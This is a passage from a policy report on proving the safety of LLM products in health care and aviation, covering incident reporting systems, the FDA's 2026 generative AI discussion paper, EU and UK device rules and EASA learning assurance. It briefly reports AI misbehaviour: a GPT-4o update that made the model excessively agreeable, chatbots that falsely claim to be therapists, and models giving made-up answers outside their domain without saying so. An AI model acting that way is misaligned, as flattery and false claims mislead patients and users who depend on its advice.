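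In aviation, LLMs are more common on the ground than in flight, and errors on the ground are harder to trace. If a mechanic follows a superseded instruction from an LLM, the part may fail months later. Investigators would probably find that the mechanic had used the wrong revision, but they might never learn that the LLM had supplied it. A mechanic's laptop has no equivalent of a flight recorder unless the airline keeps the conversations.

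The absence of a known accident doesn't rule out near misses. A dispatcher who notices before departure that a briefing left out a runway closure has no accident to report, and might describe the event as a briefing error without mentioning the software.

### Who has to report what

In the United States, medical device makers must tell the FDA, normally within 30 days, when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if they happened again, so the rules cover some near misses. Hospitals also have reporting duties, and patients and individual doctors can report voluntarily. The FDA has published these reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database.

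Staff may not realise that AI was involved in an incident. ECRI's *AI Resources* offers a guide to reporting problems with AI-enabled devices, whose topics include how to tell whether a device uses AI.

Aviation distinguishes accidents, which cause deaths or substantial damage, from incidents, which make an accident more likely. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly but an accident if it burns them. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, and courts may not use its conclusions about an accident's cause as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

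The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports of less serious events. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that NASA runs the system on behalf of the FAA and keeps the reports confidential to encourage people to submit them. NASA removes names before publishing anything. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

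| System | Who reports | Would it cover a consumer chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | Makers and hospitals must, others may | No duty to report if the chatbot is not a medical device |
| NTSB investigation | Aircraft operators must notify the board | Only if the chatbot played a part in an aircraft accident or serious incident |
| NASA's confidential system | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others may | Only if someone used it in aviation work |
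| AI Incident Database | Anyone may | Yes, but it has no investigators like the NTSB's |

The bromide case shows how easily all the official reporting systems could miss harm from a consumer chatbot. OpenAI did not sell ChatGPT as a medical device, so neither the company nor the hospital had a clear duty to file a device report. At first the patient said he took no medicines or supplements. His doctors suspected bromide largely because his chloride reading was strangely high, and bromide interferes with the usual blood test for chloride. The public knows about the case because the doctors found the cause, asked him about it and wrote an article.

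The AI Incident Database, a volunteer project, lists that article. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that such databases cover many industries and lack the specialist teams that investigate aircraft accidents. The project's volunteers can record what a newspaper reported about Wan's messages, but they can't obtain the full conversation or her medical records.

### Why a count of cases gives no rate

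Calculating an injury rate requires both the number of injuries and the number of uses, and nobody knows what share of injuries becomes public. Suppose each of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users asks one question a week, or about 15.6 billion questions a year in total, and 20 serious injuries become public in a year. The rate would be 1 in 780 million questions if those were the only injuries, but 1 in 780,000, or 20,000 injuries a year, if only 1 injury in 1,000 became public.

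The number of incident reports can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. ChatGPT's health audience grew by about 30 percent between January and July 2026, so reports of harm could have grown by the same amount even if the answers were no more dangerous. Publicity leads more people to connect an injury with a chatbot. One event can produce several reports, and the AI Incident Database has five reports on the bromide case.

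A death soon after a chatbot's answer may also be a coincidence. If 0.5 percent of those 300 million people die in a given year, about 29,000 die every week, so many will die soon after asking a health question even if the answer was perfect. Incident databases also don't count people whom a chatbot persuaded to go to hospital in time.

Much of the missing information exists, but different organisations hold it. OpenAI has the conversations and can count them, but usually doesn't learn what happened to the user afterwards. A hospital knows that a patient arrived with a blood clot but not that a chatbot had told them to rest. Linking the conversations to hospital records would require the patient's consent and strong privacy protection.

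### What health care could borrow from aviation

Marzyeh Ghassemi and Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, working with researchers, lawyers and policy analysts, proposed that health care copy parts of aviation's safety system for AI. Under their plan, described in Ouyang's *Stratospheric safety standards*, clinicians who report an unsafe AI tool would get limited immunity, as pilots do when they report an unintentional mistake. An independent body modelled on the NTSB would audit health AI systems that malfunction. Doctors would train to use AI tools, following the example of pilots' long training, and insurers could reward hospitals for good performance.

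The analogy works well for near misses. A doctor who notices that an AI scribe invented a prescription is in a similar position to a pilot who notices a misleading checklist. Both can describe the problem before anyone gets hurt, but may keep quiet if reporting it could cost them their licence. A language model also resembles a fleet of identical aircraft, because a flaw in one version can affect every user. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update for everyone. A report from one clinic could help thousands of others that use the same scribe.

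*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that unless operators, regulators and investigators are independent of one another, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them. It also cites a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate reporting from liability under the EU's AI Act.

The case for copying pilot training is less certain. The doctors in Pakistan who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's advice had all completed a course on AI. Pilots practise in simulators, where an instructor can make the automation fail without warning. Doctors might need similar practice with wrong AI advice, but someone would have to test whether it helps.

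Baseline risk is very different in the two sectors. Ouyang cites a figure for airline travel that works out to about one fatal accident in 9 million flights, and a World Health Organization estimate that hospital care harms one in ten patients in high-income countries. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the second includes much milder harm. But a plane crash is always exceptional, whereas a patient's decline after a wrong drug can look like the natural course of their illness. At one in ten, a hospital with 30,000 patients a year would have 3,000 cases of harm, so a medical equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board could investigate only a small sample.

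Medicine is also more varied than aviation. Aircraft accident investigators can compare the flight with thousands of others in the same type of aircraft, under the same procedures. Two patients who ask a chatbot about dizziness may have different illnesses, medicines and histories, and may word the question differently. The lesson from one case may therefore be hard to apply to the next, even if both involved the same model.

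Liability also limits the proposal, because a health regulator could promise to waive its own penalties, as the FAA can, but that would not stop an injured patient from suing. Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that errors in AI notes are hard to detect and could lead to lawsuits. US law already protects some reports that clinicians make to certified patient safety organisations, including one that ECRI runs, so health care would not have to build a confidential channel from scratch. But immunity gives a patient using a chatbot at home no reason to report, because they have no licence to protect.

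Aviation's openness also has limits. Darragh (2026) writes in *Pilots Hide Things From Their AME and Congress Just Admitted Why* that pilots conceal health problems from the doctors who certify them as fit to fly, because disclosing them could end their careers. In September 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed two bills to change how the FAA handles mental health and medication. According to FLYING Magazine's *Aviation Safety*, the NTSB blocked public access to investigation files because people had used AI to imitate cockpit recordings from the crash of a UPS cargo plane.

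Aviation also took decades to build its system. Ouyang reports that the United States had 51 fatal aircraft accidents in 1929, equivalent to about 7,000 a year at today's level of flying. That comparison requires records of how much people flew as well as how many aircraft crashed. A health service could keep the same kind of records for AI scribes by logging how many notes each version writes and having clinicians check a random sample against the recordings.

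## What health regulators accept as proof

A company has to prove a product's safety to a health regulator only if the product is a medical device. Many LLM products used in health care are not medical devices, so health regulators don't examine the evidence for them. Regulators are still working out what evidence should be enough for the LLM products that are. The FDA published its most detailed ideas in August 2026, but they are not binding.

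### Which products count as devices

The FDA's starting principle on generative AI (GenAI) is that the agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", as quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software functions from the definition of a device, including administrative tools and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without any link to diagnosing or treating disease.

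For LLMs, the most important exclusion covers decision support for health professionals. A function has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

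An LLM that suggests an antibiotic to a doctor and shows the relevant guideline might meet all four conditions. If it made the same suggestion to a patient, it would fail the third. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance, and it no longer intends to enforce the device rules on software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold.

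The fourth condition works only if doctors who can check a recommendation do so effectively. The CORA experiment suggests that citations, which help a product qualify for the exclusion, can also lead doctors to accept its mistakes.

The FDA has also loosened some limits on what counts as a wellness product, according to a September 2026 article in MedTech Dive. In 2024, Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that gives users personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

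### Disclaimers and general-purpose labels

The FDA works out a product's intended use from its labels, its advertising and other evidence of what the maker wants it to do. If an advertisement promises a diagnosis, a disclaimer in small print does not override that promise. But if a company makes no medical claims, the FDA does not infer a medical purpose solely from the company's knowledge that customers ask medical questions. Commercial chatbots can therefore answer millions of health questions without FDA review.

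Oscar Freyer and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024 that LLM applications with a medical purpose were already on the market without the approval that US and EU device law requires. They said regulators should enforce the existing rules while developing better ones. They warned that if regulators hesitate because large technology companies supply the products, harm to the public will eventually force them to act.

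Their argument is convincing for an app that its maker promotes as an AI doctor. It is harder to apply to a general assistant, because the law depends heavily on what the maker intends. ChatGPT's health section falls between the two. OpenAI says it is not for diagnosis or treatment, but invites users to connect their medical records. A regulator would have to decide whether explaining a user's kidney result to them is a medical purpose.

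Once a product is regulated as a medical device, the FDA seems less willing to accept disclaimers. Innolitics reports that, in the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice any less directive. So a disclaimer can help one chatbot avoid device regulation but do little for a competitor that is already regulated, even if both give identical advice.

### Whether the FDA has authorised a generative device

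The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that, as of September 2026, none of them was a generative AI device.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, reports instead that the FDA cleared an LLM-enabled product from the company UpDoc on 23 December 2025, through the 510(k) route for devices similar to an existing one. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, which suggests that fixed rules determine the medical decisions and the LLM handles the conversation with the patient.

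The two accounts may be compatible if the FDA counts a device as generative only when the model produces the medical output. If so, the UpDoc clearance is a precedent for restricting a language model but gives little guidance on how to prove that a model can make medical decisions on its own.

The FDA has also given "breakthrough" status to a few generative tools, including two features that interpret chest X-rays and draft radiology reports. This status gives a developer closer contact with the agency during development but does not authorise the tool. In Europe, Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based assistant for health professionals, was certified as a class IIb device in 2025.

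### The two axes of risk

On 18 August 2026 the FDA's device centre published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The FDA states on its web page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency also left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

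Binding policy may be years away. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance followed only years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The FDA proposes to judge risk by what the software does and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The software's role ranges from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone.

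In FDA examples cited by Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash carries little risk, but advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care or how to adjust insulin carries a lot, even though the software only provides information. Software that independently prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection is less risky than software that independently orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

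The table applies the axes to three products that the report has already discussed. The placements are illustrations, not FDA decisions.

| Product | What it does | Harm from a wrong output | What could raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note summariser for doctors | Gives information | Usually limited, but severe if it omits an allergy | The doctor cannot see what is missing |
| Triage chatbot for the public | Directs the user to act | Severe | The user may be unable to judge the advice |
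| Prescribing agent, with a doctor approving each renewal | Acts under supervision | Depends on the medicine | Hurried or routine approval |
| Prescribing agent, without individual approval | Acts alone | Depends on the medicine | Nobody sees most errors in time |

The note summariser may not be a device, and if it isn't, the axes would not apply to it. If it is, it could still pose considerable risk. WSGR, a US law firm, notes that under the FDA's scheme, even a function that only gives information can present significant risk if users cannot independently judge the output.

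The FDA would count the triage chatbot's errors in both directions, too little urgency and too much, since sending everyone to an emergency department is also harmful. The agency would also look at realistic conversations, because a chat that begins with general information about asthma can end with advice to stay at home.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which combines the severity of harm with its probability. The match is imperfect because a device's independence is different from its error rate. Suppose an unsupervised agent makes a dangerous error in 1 of 100,000 renewals, while a supervised one makes a dangerous error in 1 of 100 and doctors catch half of them. Over the same number of renewals, the supervised agent would still produce 500 times as many uncaught dangerous errors.

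Covington adds that the FDA does not explain how positions on the grid correspond to its three existing device classes, or how much evidence each position requires. A company could place its chatbot on the grid correctly and still not know whether it needs 300 test cases or a trial with 3,000 patients.

### Benchmarks for the finished product

Under the FDA's proposal, companies would test the product people will use. Scores for the foundation model alone would not be enough, because the prompt, document search, safeguards and screen design can all change the result.

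The FDA proposes ten elements for this testing, and the developer would choose among them according to the product's use and risk.

| Group | Elements | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within scope; expressing uncertainty | See how many messages pass before the chatbot tells a patient with worsening symptoms to get help |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge; gathering information; calculation; communication | Ask for a dose for a patient with weak kidneys |
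| Generalisability | Reliability; performance across groups of patients | Reword the question, or ask it in a regional dialect |
| Agents only | Planning and using tools safely | Make a tool return an error and see whether the agent notices |

Refusing too much would also count as a failure. Otherwise, a developer could get a perfect safety score from a chatbot that never answers.

The FDA wants developers to set their methods and pass marks before testing. Lenz argues that pass marks should come from the product's design requirements, and that the FDA never discusses how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary. The maker of the dispatcher's assistant would face the same problem.

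The people who judge the answers should be independent of both the device company and the model developer. The FDA says the same would apply to an LLM judge, and Innolitics reads this as permission to use one. It suggests that experts could label 1,000 of 10,000 reports and an LLM could then judge the rest. In an earlier proposal, it wanted human auditors to accept more than 95 percent of the LLM judge's decisions.

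High agreement with experts is not enough when serious errors are rare. If 1 report in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, a judge that approves every report will agree with a perfect expert 99.9 percent of the time but miss every dangerous report. Developers would have to measure separately how many dangerous reports the judge detects, and 1,000 labelled examples would contain only about one such report.

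### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks can miss problems that appear when people use a product, so the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. It describes five approaches, roughly in order of rigour and of how much they expose patients to the device. For a triage chatbot they might work like this:

1. **Retrospective evaluation:** the developer runs the chatbot on old messages from real patients and compares its advice with what they turned out to need.
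2. **Shadow deployment:** the chatbot processes live messages, but nurses handle them as usual without seeing its advice.
3. **Standardised patients:** trained actors talk to the chatbot and mention certain symptoms only if it asks.
4. **Clinician adjudication:** doctors judge the chatbot's handling of real cases, sometimes without knowing whether the advice came from a person or a machine.
5. **Prospective study:** patients use the chatbot, and researchers follow what happens to them, sometimes with random assignment to a comparison group.

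The first two expose patients to little risk but are seriously limited as tests of a chatbot. Patients never see its questions and so cannot answer them, which means the conversation cannot develop as it would in use. Actors can answer the questions, but they are not frightened or short of breath, as a real patient might be. Only a prospective study shows whether real patients understand the advice and follow it.

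According to Innolitics, the FDA would not require a prospective study in every case. The agency has not decided how large the studies should be, and it asked the public how to choose sample sizes and outcomes.

The FDA also has to decide what to compare the device with. It could use the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the median clinician in practice. WSGR reports that the FDA also asks whether to compare a device with the care patients would otherwise get, which may be a delayed appointment or no care.

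The choice of comparison could decide whether a product passes. A therapy chatbot might do better than a waiting list but worse than a therapist. Comparing it with no care is reasonable if its users have no alternative, but once it is on sale, an insurer could offer it to people who would otherwise have seen a therapist.

For a device that supports a doctor, the FDA suggests that researchers may need to test the doctor and the device together. That would be better than testing the model alone, because the share of errors that clinicians caught varied widely between trials.

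### The comparison with licensing a doctor

The FDA calls its approach competency-based. Its announcement said the approach was inspired at a high level by how physicians are trained and evaluated. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) likens it to a board exam.

The comparison has a sound basis because nobody can test a doctor on every possible patient or an LLM on every possible message. People have to infer from a sample of tasks how well either will do on others.

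That inference is safer for doctors. If a doctor recognises early ketoacidosis, an examiner can reasonably expect the doctor to know it needs urgent treatment. In one test answer, ChatGPT Health named the condition and still advised waiting. Doctors also spend years working under supervision after their exams and can lose their licence.

Chatbots also differ from doctors in scale. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 220 days a year, for 35 years will have about 154,000 consultations. If 300 million people each ask ChatGPT one health question a week, it answers 154,000 questions in about five minutes. A dangerous blind spot in a chatbot can therefore affect people all over the world on the same day, rather than only some of one doctor's patients over a career.

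A device is in some ways easier to examine than a medical student, because a developer can give it 10,000 cases in a night, repeat each one 20 times and change only the patient's age. But the result applies only to the version tested, which the supplier may replace the following month.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It asks the FDA to test specific tasks instead, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. This seems right, and most of the FDA's ten elements already lean towards specific tasks. It would be dangerous to treat a good average score across them as approval for any other task.

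Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some experts question the FDA's legal authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. U.S. states license doctors, and the FDA regulates products. An AI system that prescribes medicine could fall under both state and FDA authority, as Utah's agreement with Doctronic suggests.

Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, and that the new names could confuse companies that already have to document both.

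### Less proof before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. The company could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and check whether performance declines as patients or software change.

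Innolitics strongly supports accepting less premarket evidence in exchange for monitoring after launch. It argues that a premarket study covers only one version, frozen months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in lighter premarket requirements, but its point about versions is correct.

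Monitoring, however, finds dangerous errors after they have reached patients. Reviewing a small share of outputs, such as the 10 percent sample in Utah, also misses most of the errors.

Repeating a benchmark every night avoids this problem but detects only fairly large changes. With 500 cases, a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 3 percent would increase the expected number of failures from 5 to 15, which a company would probably notice. If the rate rose from 1 to 3 in 10,000, the test would usually show no failures before or after the change.

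The trade therefore makes more sense for a tool whose errors are quickly visible and easy to reverse, such as one that drafts letters for a doctor to approve, than for a chatbot that someone uses alone. The chatbot's maker may never learn what happened after a conversation. Premarket tests still have to rule out frequent serious errors in both.

Lenz notes that older FDA guidance already allowed data collected after a product went on sale to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data. She also thinks some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Those powers would matter most when a company has thousands of paying customers and its monitoring shows that the product should be withdrawn.

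In a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), companies can already collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

Depending on its design, the pilot could produce much better evidence than a set of written cases. People often seek therapy when they feel worst, and many would improve somewhat without it. If Limbic only measures symptoms before and after the calls, it can't separate that recovery from the effect of the treatment. Offering the service to a randomly chosen half of eligible patients first would solve this. Taking part in the pilot does not mean the FDA has found the product safe or effective.

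### Planned changes, foundation models and agents

A company normally needs new FDA clearance for a significant change to a device. In its original application, it can include a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what the risks are. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes later without applying again. Covington reports that the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

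For example, the maker of a device that summarises patient records might want to extend it to cardiology records. Its change plan could allow this if the new version omits no allergies or current medicines from its summaries of 3,000 test records, which is enough to support a claim of fewer than 1 omission in 1,000 similar records.

Such a plan is harder to write when another company controls the model, because the device maker can't describe a change that its supplier hasn't announced. The device maker could still promise to run the same tests on any new version before using it, but only if the supplier keeps the old version available until the tests are done. The FDA asked what contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect and respond to a supplier's updates.

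The FDA also proposes voluntary "master files" for foundation models. A developer such as OpenAI could give the agency confidential information about a model's design, training data, known failures in health care, and commitments to announce updates. A device maker could then refer to the file in its application without seeing the contents. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this with the files that let the FDA see how a supplier makes a drug's gel capsule while the recipe stays secret.

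A capsule supplier needs drug companies' business, but medical devices may be a tiny part of an AI developer's revenue, and the FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose. A file would also not authorise the model for any medical use, so the device maker would still have to test the finished product.

Agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps, get extra tests but no separate rules. According to Innolitics, the FDA would check whether an agent stays within its limits, detects when a tool fails and stops for human approval before doing something irreversible. Some agents, such as those that only handle documentation, may not be medical devices.

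Small error rates add up quickly when an agent performs many steps. If it gets each of 20 steps right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it will get the whole task right only about 82 percent of the time. Testing each step alone could therefore make the agent look much safer than it is.

### What patients, clinicians and companies want

RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA had received more than 500 comments offering competing advice. Much of the disagreement is about who should be responsible when a device goes wrong.

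Groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be accountable for generative AI tools, because they argue that the companies that make the tools are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That is reasonable for faults in the model, which a clinic can't examine. But a hospital chooses the patients, the workload and the training, and a developer can't control whether a tired doctor has eight seconds or two minutes to check a draft.

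The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside advisers, discussed generative devices in November 2024. RAPS reported that members debated whether accountability was a matter for the FDA at all. One speaker, Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo, worried that the humanlike style of the output gives users an impression of real intelligence. He also thought local governance was probably more important than national rules, because values differ from place to place.

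When the committee met again in November 2025, it focused on mental health. Experts worried about people turning to unregulated chatbots for support, and William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University said some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, later told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health.

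Businesses are more worried about rules that are vague or too broad. The Chamber of Commerce supports the idea of the two axes but wants worked examples, because two companies could easily place similar products differently. It also fears that sharp jumps in requirements would encourage companies to design around a category boundary instead of reducing risk. And it objects to treating a product as riskier simply because patients use it.

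A tool that helps a patient write questions for next month's appointment is less dangerous than one that tells a doctor to change a dose immediately. But a patient is generally less able than a doctor to spot a mistake in the same advice.

Some of these positions are older than the discussion paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported in January 2025 that the device industry's lobby group AdvaMed considered the FDA's powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market. In a separate consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients asked for stronger reporting and companies opposed new universal requirements, according to MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association suggested there, as 24x7 Magazine reports, that detailed monitoring plans could speed up clearance, which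 is close to what the FDA is now considering.

### The European Union

EU medical device law has no special route for LLMs. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious decline in someone's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, an outside certification body has to check the evidence. A triage chatbot sold for medical use could fall into class III, because it might tell someone having a heart attack to stay at home.

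The EU's AI Act adds requirements to those of medical device law. It treats AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs outside certification. The maker must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The certification body can check compliance with both laws together.

These duties were due to apply to devices from August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's Parliament and governments agreed on a new date of 2 August 2028. Medical LLMs remain regulated under device law in the meantime.

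In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where most of the duties for high-risk systems would no longer apply to them directly. Manufacturers would then not have to prove similar things under two laws. However, medical device law has no rules on training data as specific as the AI Act's, so regulators would have to add some to keep that protection.

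The EU's rules on foundation models go further than the FDA's voluntary files. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build products on them, with an exception for some open models. The information helps a device maker understand a model's limits, but the rule does not require the developer to test the model on patients. The Act also allows changes that a maker planned and assessed in advance, much as the FDA's change control plans do.

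### The United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates medical devices under its own 2002 regulations and also accepts many devices with European certification. These regulations put a lot of software in class I, where the maker declares that its product complies and no outside body checks the evidence. The same LLM could therefore face much less scrutiny under the British rules than under the EU's.

The National Health Service (NHS) partly makes up for this as a buyer. In April 2025, NHS England told hospitals and clinics that scribes that use generative AI to summarise consultations are likely to be medical devices and should have at least class I status. In the United States, companies generally sell similar scribes without FDA review. Class I status gives the regulator a named company to contact when something goes wrong, but it does not mean anyone outside the company has checked how often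 the scribe omits a patient's allergy.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency also runs a programme called AI Airlock, which works with companies to find out how to test difficult products. In September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. Like the FDA, the commission has to consider how much a maker should prove before patients use a product and how much it can find out afterwards.

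## What aviation regulators accept as proof

Neither EASA nor the FAA has finished rules for proving that a language model is safe. EASA is writing general requirements for AI, which it will then apply to particular areas of aviation. The FAA starts from individual products and agrees with each applicant on the evidence needed. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the two approaches. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would like to prove safety once and have both regulators accept the result.

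### EASA's four levels of AI

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by how they share work with their users. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not EASA decisions.

| Level | What the AI does | Possible use of an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting an archive of old safety reports by topic |
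| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Comparing airports for a crew that has to divert |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Entering a new route, which the pilot can cancel |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Rerouting delivery drones overnight |

The levels describe how much authority the AI has, which is different from how much harm it could do. A level 1 assistant that recommends an airport with a closed runway is more dangerous than a level 2 system that adjusts the cabin lighting. EASA therefore also considers how bad a failure would be, as it does for conventional systems.

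Most of the LLM uses that aviation companies have disclosed would probably be level 1. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects to approve no level 2 systems before 2035, and no systems that humans cannot override before 2050.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and warned against rules that could give AI even limited authority over safety-critical operations. But a crew can hand over a decision without such rules. If tired pilots always take the first airport on the assistant's list, the assistant is choosing the airport, even though it is officially a level 1 system. EASA acknowledges that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and asks for training, alerts and a workable way to override the system.

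### Learning assurance

Because engineers can't trace requirements to code in a neural network, EASA asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the data and the training. Suppose a company trains a network to read runway signs from a camera. Based on the objectives that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, it would have to:

1. Define what the network must recognise, how accurately and in what conditions.
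2. Collect images that represent those conditions, check their labels, and keep separate sets for training and testing.
3. Record the data, settings and software behind each version of the network.
4. Measure accuracy on independent images, estimate how much worse it could be on new ones, and test the effect of small disturbances such as glare.
5. Install a fixed version on the aircraft's computer and show that it behaves like the version that passed the tests.

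The fifth step would matter for an LLM too. Developers often store a large model's weights at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller computer. This can change some of its answers, so tests of the original model don't automatically apply to the compressed one.

Learning assurance doesn't prove that the network is right for every input. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's latest guidance, explains that EASA accepts this and aims to keep the uncertainty within known limits. Christensen and colleagues cite a review of other methods, including mathematical proofs, runtime monitors and design restrictions, which found that none was enough by itself at every level of criticality.

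### The operational design domain

The operational design domain is the declared conditions under which an AI component is meant to work. For the sign reader, it might include daylight, taxiing below 30 knots and signs of a standard design. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, describe such definitions as central to learning assurance.

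EASA treats the declared domain as a "proxy" for traceability, according to the blog post. When the network reads a blurred sign as "B4", an engineer can't trace that reading to a specific requirement, but can show that the camera, the light and the aircraft's speed were within the conditions the company declared and tested.

Testers also use the domain to decide what to cover. If the sign reader must handle four kinds of light, three kinds of weather, five speed ranges and six types of sign, there are 360 combinations. At 100 images each, the company needs 36,000 images, which is a lot of work but feasible. In operation, ordinary software can switch the reader off when the aircraft goes too fast or the light fades.

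The maker of an assistant that summarises notices to pilots could also declare a domain. The domain might include only English notices in the standard format, for named aircraft types, with no more than 40 notices per flight. Software could enforce these limits, and they would be useful, but the briefings could still vary enormously in meaning. If there are 50 kinds of notice and a briefing contains 40 different kinds, more than 10 billion combinations are possible, and a closed taxiway may matter only in combination with something else.

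It is also harder to tell when an LLM is operating outside its domain. The pilots' association warned that AI may respond to such a situation with a "made-up solution" and not tell the user. A visibility sensor can detect fog, but an unusual sentence in a correctly formatted notice triggers no alarm, and the model will normally summarise it as fluently as the rest.

### Which demands a language model can meet

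The next table applies EASA's demands to the notice assistant, assuming that the maker uses another company's foundation model and keeps the version fixed.

| Demand | Can the maker meet it? |
|---|---|
| State the intended function and its limits | Yes, though "include every notice that matters" remains hard to define |
| Show that the training data is suitable | Usually not for the foundation model, only for data the maker added |
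| Document how the model was produced | Only if the supplier provides the records |
| Measure performance on independent data | Yes, with new and private briefings that experts have marked |
| Show that small changes don't upset it | Partly, by rewording and reordering notices |
| Give users a suitable explanation | Partly, by linking each statement to the original notice |
| Control changes to the model | Yes, if the maker runs it or the supplier keeps the version available |
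| Record data for monitoring and investigations | Yes, by saving the inputs, outputs and version number |

The missing training history is the largest gap. Using a model with public weights doesn't necessarily close this gap, because a developer can publish the weights without the training data. Extra training on an airline's old briefings would add some well-documented data, but the model would still have learned from a huge body of undocumented text.

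EASA distinguishes explanations for engineers and investigators from explanations for the people using the system. An LLM can write a convincing reason for leaving out a notice, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe how the model came to leave it out. A link to the original notice is more useful because the dispatcher can check it. Notices the model dropped would have no link, so the screen would have to list them separately.

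A narrower tool, such as the one that sorts logbook entries into fixed chapters, comes closer to meeting EASA's objectives. But if it uses a foundation model, its maker still can't account for the training data, so even this tool might not meet all of the objectives as written.

### The rule proposal leaves generative AI for later

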